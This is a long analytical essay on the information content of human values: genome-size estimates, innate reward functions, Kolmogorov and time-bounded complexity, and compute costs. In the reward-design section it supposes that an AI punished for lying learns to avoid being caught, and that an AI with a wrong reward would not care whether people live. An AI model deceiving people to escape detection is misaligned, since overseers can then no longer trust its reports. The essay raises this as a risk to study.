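In a 2022 talk, John Wentworth, who works on how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, estimated the complexity of the inborn generators of human values, meaning whatever people couldn't learn from their surroundings. He set aside the genes that seem to handle "mere biology", including those that humans share with plants. He concluded that the generators are no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector, a crude circuit that responds to anything roughly face-shaped, such as two dark patches above a third.

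Suppose, for illustration, that one detector takes 10,000 bits to specify. A hundred detectors would then take a million bits, or 125 KB, about 1/500 of the 63 MB of DNA under selection. Wentworth offered his figure as a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few round numbers, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

One listener thought he had discarded too much. The genes that build the thyroid can affect values, because thyroid disorders change people's moods, and their moods affect what they say they value. People who felt no pain in their skin, or saw ultraviolet light, or went through adolescence in two days, would probably have different values from ours even if all their brain genes were the same. It's also hard to list the brain genes, because over 80% of human genes are active in at least one of the 190 brain structures covered by the Allen Human Brain Atlas,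 a map of gene activity.

How much this raises the estimate depends on how the description will be used. The genes for the thyroid specify its tissue, its hormones and the enzymes that make them. Only the gland's effect on the brain matters for values, and a programmer building a mind directly might capture most of that effect in a line or two linking low levels of a certain hormone to low mood and little energy. Someone simulating growth from the egg would need the genes themselves. So Wentworth can leave out the thyroid genes if somebody writes a shorter version of the generator, but that person would first have to learn which organs influence values and how.

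### Concepts that genes cannot locate

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has a different reason to think the inborn part is small. He starts with a problem in AI. Suppose programmers want a neural network to value trees. The network will probably learn a concept of a tree in training, but nobody can say beforehand which of its millions of numbers will encode that concept. The programmers therefore can't write code in advance that reads the network's estimate of how many trees there are and rewards it accordingly.

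Turner thinks that genes are in a similar position with the brain. When a child learns what death is, some pattern of neurons comes to represent it, but the location of that pattern depends on the child's experience. Genes therefore can't build in a circuit that makes a person afraid whenever they think about death. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, makes the same point in *Inner alignment in the brain*. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, represents each learned pattern by an essentially random set of neurons, so an instinct has no predetermined place to connect to.

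Genes can wire circuits to cells whose positions are the same in everyone, such as the ones that carry signals from the eye. A crude detector for cute faces could work this way and trigger a feeling of reward. Turner lists things that genes can't detect directly, such as thinking about one's family, considering cheating on a partner, suspecting a scam, and judging that someone has higher status. These are much closer to what people mean by values. He infers that genes specify something fairly simple, mainly the brain's learning machinery, its reward systems and some settings that control how each region learns. On this view, people learn most of their values.

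One could object that concepts might settle in roughly the same place in most brains, and that evolution could have exploited this. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth organise parts of the brain very differently. If concern for others depended on a circuit tied to the usual location of the concept of a person, people born blind would lack that concern, and they don't. After a discussion with another researcher, he put the chance that genes can access several such mental events at about 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

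This is a good argument against direct wiring, but instincts can also work indirectly. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees. A simple inborn circuit picks out the target at an age when the target is almost always the mother, and the gosling then learns what its mother looks like. Goslings that hatch in front of a human follow the human, which is consistent with such a crude inborn circuit. Hunger works differently. Animals regulated their food intake long before they had large brains, and signals from those older systems enter the brain at fixed places, so genes can attach reward to the relief of hunger and leave the animal to learn what food is.

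Byrnes considers a harder case in *Reward Function Design*. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that a person believes is nearby and can't see. If fear came only from the sight of a spider, closing one's eyes would bring relief. Byrnes proposes that a small predictor in the brain learns which thoughts occur when the inborn detector is triggered. It learns this while a spider is visible, but it will also respond to the thought of a hidden one because the two thoughts have a lot in common. He uses the same idea to explain how people can feel sympathy for a friend who is far away.

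If these proposals are right, Turner lists too many things as beyond the reach of genes. His conclusion about size would still hold, because each indirect route consists of a simple cue and a general learning rule, and neither needs much DNA.

### Miller's reply from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, rejects this view. In a 2022 essay he criticised shard theory, Turner and Quintin Pope's theory that human values are learned habits of thought that grew out of crude inborn reward circuits. Miller considers it a modern version of the blank slate, the idea that the mind starts out empty and gets almost all its content from upbringing.

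His objection to the argument about concepts is that genes never need to find anything in a finished brain. Mutations produce slightly different bodies, and the genes behind the more successful ones spread. If evolution had to read the design of a finished organ back into DNA, no animal would have a spine or a heart. This reply doesn't address Turner's claim that learned concepts are unusual because they have no fixed position. A spine, by contrast, forms in the same part of every embryo, so later-acting genes can rely on its being there.

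Miller's better reply uses evidence about the cortex. Shard theory assumes that cortical circuits start out mostly random and get their structure from learning. Miller cites brain-imaging and gene-expression studies that find genetic influence on structure and connections throughout the cortex, as well as in the older regions beneath it. This makes a completely random start unlikely, but it doesn't show that genes specify particular concepts in the cortex, since they could influence the thickness of connections without determining what any of them represent.

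His main evidence is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that genetic differences explain:

$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to genetic differences}}{\text{total variation in the trait}}.$$

A 2015 survey of twin studies covered 17,804 traits, most of them behavioural, and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same household usually made a negligible difference. According to Miller, political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable. Genetic influence often increases with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argues that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates.

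These findings count against the view that parents and schools determine what children come to value, but they don't measure how much information about values the genome contains. Almost everyone is born with ten fingers because of their genes, yet the heritability of finger number is low, since most people with fewer lost them in accidents. A trait can also be heritable when the genome contains very little information about it. For example, one of a gene's two variants might make new experiences slightly more rewarding, so that people with it travel more, read more widely and leave their parents' religion more often. Religious belief would then be partly heritable, although the gene has nothing to do with religion and the difference between its variants amounts to one bit. The effect could well grow with age, as people gain more freedom to seek out what they enjoy.

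So a small set of inborn drives is compatible with high heritability for abstract values. Miller's evidence does count against the very smallest sets, because most behavioural traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. This suggests that inborn differences in values don't come from just a few variants. But even ten thousand variants with two versions each would amount to only 10,000 bits for each copy of the genome.

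### How long the reward function might be

If Turner is broadly right, much of the inborn part of human values lies in the innate reward function, the brain circuits that mark some events as good or bad and so steer learning. Byrnes has tried to estimate its length. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and cerebellum and starts out largely untrained, and a steering part, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains genetically specified circuits. He estimates that the steering part makes up only about 4% of the brain's volume.

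He compares these circuits to what programmers call business logic, the parts of a program that implement specific requirements, such as the rules for a particular tax. The hypothalamus, a region of about four cubic centimetres, contains many examples. When researchers stimulate its NPY/AgRP neurons, an animal eats more. In rats, a signal that follows a meal makes other cells release oxytocin, a hormone that encourages friendly and sexual behaviour. This rule is useful because a hungry rat is better off looking for food, and a programmer could write one like it in a few lines.

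In *Book review*, which discusses neuroscientist Gareth Leng's book on the hypothalamus, Byrnes notes that only 25,000 genes build the entire body, including the brain. He guesses, with low confidence, that a reasonably complete account of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode (a program outline written for human readers), and certainly not millions. In an online exchange about how hard it would be to give a machine human values, he estimates that the innate reward function would take dozens to hundreds of lines.

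The two figures need not conflict, because the hypothalamus also manages hormones and the daily rhythm of sleep, so a complete account of it should be longer than an account of reward alone. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the reward function as specifying that pain is bad, that eating when hungry is good, and "dozens of other things".

If a line of pseudocode has 40 characters of 8 bits each, a hundred lines take 32,000 bits, or 4 KB, and three thousand take 960,000 bits, or 120 KB. Both are far smaller than the 63 MB of DNA under selection, but pseudocode relies on what its reader already knows. "If a friend looks happy, give a small reward" takes one line, but the programmer still has to work out how to detect a friend. Byrnes's figures are therefore closer to conditional complexity, the number of bits needed given a programmer's knowledge, than to the number needed without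 it.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution probably built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex, so that each learns what the animal needs. If so, a description of reward alone would miss part of what is inborn. The distribution of cell types gives this general picture some support. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the brain's neurons, but the greatest variety of cell types is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. This is what one would expect if genes specify these deep steering structures in detail and mostly repeat a standard module elsewhere.

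### The full account

All these estimates concern what is inborn, and an adult's values also depend on what happened to the person. Let g be the genome, e the environment and D the rules of development, so that the adult's values are V = D(g, e). A program can print V by first producing g, then producing e with the help of g, and then applying D. Its length gives an upper bound:

$$K(\text{values}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{environment} \mid \text{genome}) + K(\text{rules of development}) + c.$$

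The environment term covers everything outside the genome that affects the growing person, including the womb, upbringing and culture. It must also cover chance events inside the body, such as which of two neighbouring nerve fibres arrived first, because D can only produce a definite result if the program supplies them. The genome appears after the bar because knowing it can slightly shorten the description of the environment. For example, parents who pass on genes for musical talent may also fill the house with instruments.

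Critics who infer from the genome's small size that human values are simple leave out the second and third terms. The third, which probably matters less, includes the laws of physics and chemistry and the machinery of the fertilised egg, without which DNA does nothing. The genome is like a program in a language that only living cells run. That language doesn't appear to have human values built in, since much the same machinery reads the DNA of yeast, oak trees and whales.

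The environment term could be very large. Suppose a child's values depended on one bit of experience for every waking second up to the age of eighteen. With sixteen waking hours a day, this is about 380 million bits, or 47 MB, which is close to the size of the functional genome. The true figure might be far higher, since the senses deliver much more than one bit a second, or far lower, since most moments probably have no effect on what a person cares about. By contrast, a game-playing program that learns entirely by playing against itself has almost no environment term, because its own rules generate all its experience.

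The claim that the genome argument does support treats the environment as free input:

$$K(\text{values} \mid \text{environment}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{rules of development}) + c'.$$

Given a particular human life history, specifying the values it produces takes at most about 775 MB, plus the rules of development. This is true whether Turner or Miller is right, because they disagree only about how far below this bound the real figure lies. The bound could also be very loose, because the genome includes instructions for making a liver, and a description of what people care about doesn't need most of them.

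Whose values the description has to reproduce makes a difference as well. To specify the values of one particular woman in Lagos, a program needs her own genetic variants and every event that shaped her. If the aim is only to produce the values of some typical human, the program may choose whichever typical human has the shortest description. Writing T for the set of typical human values,

$$\min_{V \in T} K(V) \le K(V_{\text{one person}}) \quad \text{for every typical person}.$$

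Suppose that 10,000 accidents of development each push a person's tastes one way or the other with equal probability. Describing one person's exact tastes could then take up to 10,000 extra bits. A program that generates a typical human could instead choose all 10,000 outcomes with a short formula that imitates coin tosses, producing a person who never lived but whom no one would find strange. It could fill in neutral mutations and much of the detail of a childhood the same way.

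Wentworth has this weaker target in mind. He expects that an AI with the right generator and human-like data would arrive at values that differ from a person's only about as much as people in similar surroundings differ from one another. That would be a major achievement, but the AI might not share any particular person's values. The surroundings also matter, since the same genome would presumably produce rather different values in a Stone Age childhood than in a modern one, and the genome doesn't determine which a developer should supply.

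### Must the generator be exact?

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile was about descriptions of values. Some critics hope that errors matter less in the drives that generate values, so that a roughly human set of drives would still produce roughly human values.

Byrnes thinks this hope is dangerous. His example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* concerns programs such as AlphaZero, which learn board games by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A program that receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss becomes very good at winning. If the two numbers are swapped, it becomes just as good at losing, which in the case of Reversi amounts to mastering a different game that Byrnes calls Anti-Reversi. The swap changes only a few characters of code, but it alters the program's judgement of nearly every position. Byrnes argues that a newborn with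 a different innate reward function would likewise become an adult with wildly different preferences. He expects a powerful AI with the wrong reward function to be indifferent to whether people live or die.

In the exchange where he gave his lower estimate, the other participant replied that reversing the sign is an unrepresentative error and that brains tolerate smaller changes to their rewards. The reply also borrowed Turner's argument that if simple functions of sense data, together with culture, are enough to produce human values, then many other simple functions would probably do so too. Evolution probably found these circuits without much difficulty, which suggests that they didn't have to be very precise.

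A small example shows how both could be right. Suppose an agent's reward is

$$R = \text{own welfare} + \lambda \times \text{others' welfare},$$

and suppose that its learned preferences follow R. With λ = 0.1, the agent gives up one unit of its own welfare whenever others gain more than ten. If a programmer writes 0.05 by mistake, the agent holds out for a gain of twenty. It is less generous but still recognisably decent. If the programmer leaves the term out, the agent never gives up anything for others, and with λ = −0.1 it pays to hurt them. Missing the size of λ by half does modest damage, and getting the sign wrong, which is an error of a single bit, ruins everything. A count of how many bits are wrong therefore says very little about how bad the outcome will be.

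Human variation is some evidence that the genome can vary without changing basic values. People differ genetically in how rewarding they find company, novelty and food, yet the great majority come to value friendship and dislike cruelty. But these differences are small changes to one shared design, in brains that learn in nearly the same way, so we can't infer from them how a design with a missing part would behave.

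The argument from evolution is weaker. Nobody knows how easy the human reward function was to find. Selection acted on vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and it could build on existing circuits for hunger and danger. It also kept removing harmful variants, which can produce a precise result without foresight. And evolution found many other reward functions, including those of tigers, cuckoos and parasitic wasps, none of which shows much sign of a sense of justice. Their brains differ from ours in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a workable reward function is much easier to find than one that makes an animal kind.

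Learned values also differ from the rewards that shaped them, as Byrnes himself describes in *Reward Function Design*. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their reward circuits would respond strongly to it. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to changing their own reward function to suit their values. This supports the critics to some extent, since values that have already formed can survive a flawed reward. But it is also a problem for programmers, because even a well-chosen reward function doesn't determine which values the machine will end up with.

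The errors most likely to matter may also be hard to notice. A programmer might give an AI a negative reward for lying. The AI can receive that reward only when somebody detects the lie, so its experience is the same as if the programmer had punished it for getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable AI to learn to avoid getting caught. In his view, the human drives behind honesty and compassion avoid this problem because they respond partly to a person's own thoughts, not only to what other people can see. If that's correct, a generator that copied the list of human rewards but left out this feature could go badly wrong, even if it matched the original in almost every other respect.

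Nobody can yet check how much error the human reward function would tolerate, because nobody has written it down. Byrnes has published hypotheses about parts of it, including a set of connected cell groups that would produce both compassion and spite. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says he means only to indicate what kind of algorithms researchers should look for, not to describe them completely or accurately. The May 2026 version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still has the subtitle "a sketch". The estimates of dozens, hundreds or thousands of lines of code are therefore guesses.

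## What it costs to run a short description

Even someone who wrote down the whole generator of human values, including the genome, the rules of development and a suitable environment, would still have to run it to find out what those values are. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the computation this takes, so a very short description can still be useless.

### Perfect chess and AlphaZero

Chess has a finite number of positions, and the rules on repetition guarantee that every game ends. Each position s therefore has an exact value V(s), which is 1 if White can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw and −1 if Black can force a win. One rule computes it:

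$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the result} & \text{if the game is over at } s,\\ \max_m V(s_m) & \text{if White is to move},\\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{if Black is to move}, \end{cases}$$

where s_m is the position after move m. The rule follows every line of play to its end and assumes that each player always picks the best move. A programmer could write it, together with the rules of chess, in a few thousand characters. The Kolmogorov complexity of perfect chess judgement is therefore at most some tens of thousands of bits.

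Nobody can run the program, because chess has too many positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the number at about 10⁴⁷. A computer that processed 10²⁰ positions a second, without repeating any, would need about 10²⁷ seconds, which is more than two billion times the age of the universe.

AlphaZero also starts from little more than the rules, but it gets a usable answer. In 2018 Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, described how it learns. The program begins with a neural network full of random numbers. Given a position, the network returns a probability p_m for each possible move m and an estimate v of the final result. Before choosing a move, the program uses the network to explore many continuations, which gives it better move probabilities π_m. When the game ends with result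 z, it adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_m \pi_m \log p_m,$$

plus a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part is large when the network predicted the result badly, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those that the exploration produced.

Training AlphaZero to play chess took about nine hours. 5,000 specialised chips played games while 16 others adjusted the network, a total of roughly 45,000 chip-hours, or five years on a single chip. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on the project, reports 44 million training games. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a conventional champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost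 6.

The finished network has a short description too. If the programmers fixed the order of the calculations and replaced the random numbers with a formula that imitates them, the rules and the learning procedure would always produce the same network. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of that code, however many numbers the network contains. AlphaZero's judgement is very good, but the six losses show that it isn't perfect, and no one knows how many of the 839 draws a perfect player would have won. Its developers settled for an approximation because the exact calculation was impossible. Anyone who runs a generator of human values would presumably also settle for an approximation, the values of some typical person.

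### Adding time to the measure

The most direct repair is to set a deadline. The time-bounded complexity of a string x is

$$K^t(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) \text{ outputs } x \text{ in at most } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity as the best compression possible when decompression has to finish within a set time. In the version in Lu and Oliveira's *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), the time limit depends on the length of the string being compressed, and might be the cube of that length. Switching to a different universal computer can change the program's length by a constant and slow the program down by a modest factor, so the choice of machine matters little, as it does without a time limit.

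K^t(x) falls as the deadline gets later, and it reaches K(x) if the deadline is late enough. With a short deadline, the shortest program may have to contain the answer. In chess, for example, programmers have worked backwards from the final positions and stored the best move for every endgame position with up to six pieces, and for some with seven. A chess program can look up a move in this table almost at once, but the table is enormous. A few pages of code could regenerate it, given a great deal of computing time.

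Human values have a similar range of descriptions. At the fast end is a record of an adult brain. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a forecast of when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, uses a figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, a record of them would take about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bits. This is a generous upper bound for values alone, because the record would also include telephone numbers and the skill of riding a bicycle. At the slow end is a shorter description, the genome's 6.2 billion bits plus whatever the environment adds, which growing up turns into an adult brain.

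Leonid Levin proposed a different repair in 1984. His measure, Kt, puts length and time into one number:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\{|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : U(p) \text{ outputs } x \text{ in } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

Kt adds one bit each time a program's running time doubles. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates the measure with a very short program that is impractical because it runs for a million years before it answers. Unlike K, Kt is computable. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) shows that Kt(x) is at least log₂|x|, because writing x down takes |x| steps, and at most about |x| + log₂|x|, because a program can always contain x and print it.

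The logarithm looks like an odd choice until one asks how long a blind search would take to find x. Give each program p a fraction 2^−|p| of a computer's time, so that short programs get the most. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about

$$t \times 2^{|p|} = 2^{|p| + \log_2 t}$$

steps in total. So 2 to the power Kt(x) is roughly the time that a search through all programs needs to produce x, provided that the searcher can recognise x on sight. Lu and Oliveira use prime numbers as their example, since a computer can check quickly whether a number is prime. If some prime of a given length has a low Kt, Levin's search will find a prime of that length quickly.

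The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a third quantity, logical depth, in the 1980s. A common form of his definition is

$$D_s(x) = \min\{\text{running time of } p : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\},$$

the shortest time in which a program within s bits of the minimum length can produce x. A string of coin tosses has a high K but is shallow, because the program that prints it is close to the shortest and runs quickly. The first ten billion digits of pi have a low K and are deeper, since every short program for them has to calculate. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, contrasts a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take many bits to describe, but any similar arrangement of gas molecules is as easy to make, whereas evolution needed millions of years to sort the condor's genes from those of failed birds.

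Szabo warns that depth measures the computation needed to produce an object, and that it is a mistake to value an object because it took a lot of computation. A long history doesn't make human values good. It may make them hard to reproduce, but nobody can work out their depth, because depth is defined using K(x), which is unknown.

### A lifetime, evolution and eighty bits

Cotra's report is the usual source for estimates of the computation needed to make a mind. Her central estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so a billion seconds, or about 32 years, takes 10²⁴ operations. Her median estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved is about 10⁴¹ operations.

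For comparison, if each of the 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's training games did 10¹⁴ simple operations a second, nine hours of training would have taken about 1.6 × 10²² operations. The last column of the table assumes a computer that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the speed of a very large AI data centre.

| Process | Operations | Bits that running time adds to Kt | Time on the assumed computer |
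|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess training | 1.6 × 10²² | 74 | 3 minutes |
| A human lifetime of brain activity | 10²⁴ | 80 | 3 hours |
| A rerun of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 136 | 30 trillion years |
| Perfect chess, at one operation per position | 10⁴⁷ | 156 | 3 × 10¹⁹ years |

Rerunning evolution adds only 56 bits more to Kt than running one lifetime, a difference the size of a seven-letter word. Perfect chess adds 20 bits more than evolution. If a generator of human values were a million bits long, its Kt would be 1,000,080 with a lifetime's running time and 1,000,136 with evolution's. Removing one short line of code would change Kt more than cutting the running time from trillions of years to an afternoon.

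Kt correctly measures the work in a blind search, where one more bit of program doubles the work. A hard limit on operations is more informative for a developer who already has a program and wants to run it. One year on the assumed computer allows about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The lifetime fits within that limit three thousand times over, evolution exceeds it by a factor of about 30 trillion, and the description of perfect chess by full search is ruled out.

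Any particular time limit is arbitrary, and a generator that takes 1% too long does not count. The limit will also rise as computers improve. One could instead keep Levin's formula and give time more weight, and *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* treats K and Kt as two members of a family of measures with different weights. But no fixed weight marks the point at which a process becomes impractical to run. Stating a description's length together with its running time avoids the need to choose a limit or a weight, and loses no information.

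### How firm the estimates are

The lifetime figure depends on how much of a neuron's detail matters. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives about 1,000 operations a second for a very simple model of a neuron and 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. More detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together take 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the simple one. For 10¹¹ neurons and a billion seconds, the total is between 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ operations. Kt would change by only 33 bits across this ten-billion-fold range.

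Cotra's median estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative AI by this analogy is 10²⁷, not 10²⁴, and she raises it to 10²⁸ after discounting the lowest possibilities. These estimates are for ability, not for giving a machine human values. None of the figures includes the computation for a body or a world for the child to live in.

The evolution figure is less certain, and Cotra describes her work on it as less detailed than her work on neural networks. Shulman and Bostrom made a separate estimate by multiplying the number of neurons in all living animals, about 10²⁵ by their count, by a billion years. To simulate this within a year, a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. (Their inputs appear to give 10³⁴ for the lower end, which makes no practical difference.) They judged in 2012 that even another century of hardware progress at the usual rate wouldn't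 provide enough computing power.

Engineers might need less computation than evolution did. Much of natural selection goes into matters such as the race between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to say which. The computation needed could also be higher than their estimate, which counts only nervous systems, because a simulation would also have to model a physically realistic world. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, therefore objects to using Cotra's figure as an upper limit.

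Shulman and Bostrom raise the further problem that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. People can exist only on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we would see the same history whether it evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In the second case, one rerun of 10⁴¹ operations would almost certainly fail, and a developer would need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

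The length of the description hardly reflects the extra computation. A program that already contained the number of a successful run would need only that one run, and it would be only about 3,300 bits longer, because log₂(10¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 3,322. The only difficulty would be learning which number to put in.

Shulman and Bostrom think the evidence rules out many of the ways intelligence could be so improbable, partly because some abilities evolved several times independently. Under some theories of how observers should reason about their own existence, the worry disappears. But their argument is about intelligence, and a rerun of evolution could produce intelligent animals that care about nothing humans care about. Nobody knows how often that would happen.

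A developer who wants human values doesn't need to rerun evolution, because anyone can download its result, the human genome. The only computation left is simulating how a person develops from that genome.

### Whether growth has a shortcut

The 10²⁴ operations of a lifetime assume that a brain exists and that somebody knows which of its activities to imitate. A developer who has only the genome knows neither, and would have to start with the fertilised egg. The crudest method is to simulate every atom. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time. At just one operation per atom per step, eighteen years would take

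$$7 \times 10^{27} \times 10^{15} \times 5.7 \times 10^{8} \approx 4 \times 10^{51}$$

operations, which is far more than the estimate for all of evolution. Running the generator is feasible only if someone can replace nearly all of the chemistry with something simpler.

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger doubts that a shortcut exists for the brain. In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), he argues that the genome starts a process of growth, in which each stage creates the conditions for the next, and contains no plan of the finished wiring. He calls this algorithmic growth and compares it to Rule 110, which generates patterns from a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries defines the whole rule. The patterns are intricate, and nobody knows a general way to predict them except to work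 through the rows.

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, agree that the genome doesn't contain a picture of the organism. They compare it to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images into that layer and reconstructs them from it. Trained on images of horses, such a network can produce images of horses it has never seen. In their comparison, evolution did the compressing and the growing embryo does the reconstruction.

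An engineer builds an autoencoder's entire decoder in advance, but an embryo makes its own as it grows. The egg starts with proteins that read only some genes. As cells divide and specialise, they make new proteins that read genes that were inaccessible before. Nobody can apply the machinery of the last stage directly to the DNA, because the earlier stages have to produce that machinery. This supports Hiesinger's view that the order of growth matters.

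Their paper also gives a reason for hope, which is that much of development is self-correcting. Mitchell and Cheney borrow an image from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who in 1957 pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. A small push near a fork can change the ball's course, but elsewhere the ball returns to the valley floor. The genes shape the valleys, and physical processes do most of the rest. If many paths end in the same place, a simulation could be much coarser than one that follows each molecule, as long as it gets the valleys right.

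### What the genomic bottleneck shows

Research on the "genomic bottleneck", the gap between the size of the genome and the size of the brain, tests how much a small code can specify. Naming one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the partners of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. In *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), Shuvaev and his co-workers, including the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, proposed that evolution instead favours compact rules that generate the connections.

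Zador's group tested this on artificial networks by giving each neuron a short label and training a second, much smaller network to take the labels of two neurons and return the strength of the connection between them. The small network acts as the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) traces the idea to biology, where molecules on the surfaces of growing nerve cells help determine which cells connect. In a 2024 paper, Zador's group reported compressing the connections of several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. In some cases, the regenerated network performed nearly as well without any training of its own as the fully trained original.

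*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a related result for networks trained on two small problems, one of which was to work out whether a count is odd or even. When a small network generated their connections, they performed as well as with ordinary training, but the connections were far more compressible. So ordinary learning can find a solution much more complicated than the task requires. Something similar may be true of people, in which case a record of one person's brain would be much longer than a description that serves equally well.

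These experiments also weaken the idea that a short code must be slow to unpack. The small network produces each connection in one quick calculation, without stages of growth. Most of the computation came earlier, when the researchers searched for a small network that worked. However, they compressed skills at fairly simple tasks, and an adult's values also depend on years of experience that a newborn's wiring doesn't contain.

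### What irreducibility proves

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied Rule 110, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with appreciably less work than running it step by step. Some processes must be like this, because a standard theorem in computer science shows that for any reasonable time limit, there are problems a computer can solve within the limit but not in much less time.

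The theorem isn't about embryos, and nobody has proved that human development is irreducible. Such proofs are rare even for simple mathematical problems. Irreducibility is plausible for the exact state of a brain, down to each synapse, because small accidents affect the result and there is no obvious way to skip simulating them. But a developer doesn't need the exact state. Predicting the weather on a given day next year may require simulating every day before it, though anyone can predict that July in Madrid will be hot. People's attachment to their friends may likewise be predictable without simulating every step of their development.

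But we are confident that a child will come to value friendship because we have seen many other children, not because we worked it out from DNA. Someone who had the human genome but had never met a person might find no such regularity to rely on, and in practice they might have to simulate the child's development to learn what the child would value.

Irreducibility also doesn't determine how much computation a process takes. If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ steps and none can be skipped, the assumed computer still finishes in three hours. Once a process has run, others can use its result without repeating it, as players do when they look up an endgame. Several billion people have already grown up, so developers can study them or their writing instead of simulating a person from an egg.

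### Raising a person

People ordinarily run the generator by having a child. The chemistry happens in the physical world, so no one has to simulate any atoms. An adult brain uses about 20 watts. At that rate, eighteen years of brain activity use about 3,200 kilowatt-hours, which a 100-megawatt data centre uses in about two minutes.

The process uses little energy but a lot of almost everything else. It takes about two decades, and nothing shortens it much. It requires a body, a mother to carry the child, and people to look after the child. If one adult gave the child four hours of attention a day until it was eighteen, that would come to about 26,000 hours, or thirteen years of full-time work, not counting the time of teachers, doctors and friends.

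Raising a person produces someone with human values, but it doesn't give a developer a description of them. The values lie in a pattern of synapses that nobody can read, so the process doesn't directly help someone who has to put human values into a machine.

One could raise a machine instead, which is close to what Wentworth and others suggest when they propose combining humanlike drives with humanlike experience. The machine might think thousands of times faster than a child, but the people talking to it would not. If its values depend on how they respond, raising it can't go much faster than they respond. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because it played both sides, and the rules of chess supplied a complete world that took very little computation to simulate, so a move took about 40 milliseconds. At an hour each, its 44 million games would have taken about 5,000 years to play one after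 another.

Playing the machine a recording of a real childhood would be faster, but a recording can't respond to what the machine does. A child who hits his brother sees him cry, and a recording of a gentler child contains no such scene. Simulated parents could respond at any speed, but they would have to react as real parents do, so their makers would already need to have captured human values. If the simulation were good enough, what happened to the people in it might also matter morally.

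Mistakes would also be slow to appear. If a flaw in the machine's drives appeared only in adulthood, as some do in people, each correction would take another childhood. Twenty attempts in a row, at eighteen years each, would take 360 years. A team could run many attempts at once, but it would have to wait for each generation to grow up before learning from it.

### The cost of finding the program

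The discussion so far has assumed that someone has the generator and only needs to run it. A developer who has only the human behaviour and opinions it produces would have to infer a short program from them, and this can be impossible in practice even when the program is short and fast.

Cryptography depends on short descriptions that are quick to run but hard to find. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks like coin tosses. With a seed of 256 bits, it can produce a million bits in a fraction of a second. The Kolmogorov complexity of the string is at most 256 bits plus the length of the program, and the same bound holds even under a strict time limit. But somebody who sees only the million bits has no known way to recover the seed except to try every possible one. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, and a computer that tested 10²⁰ a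 second would need more than 10⁴⁹ years.

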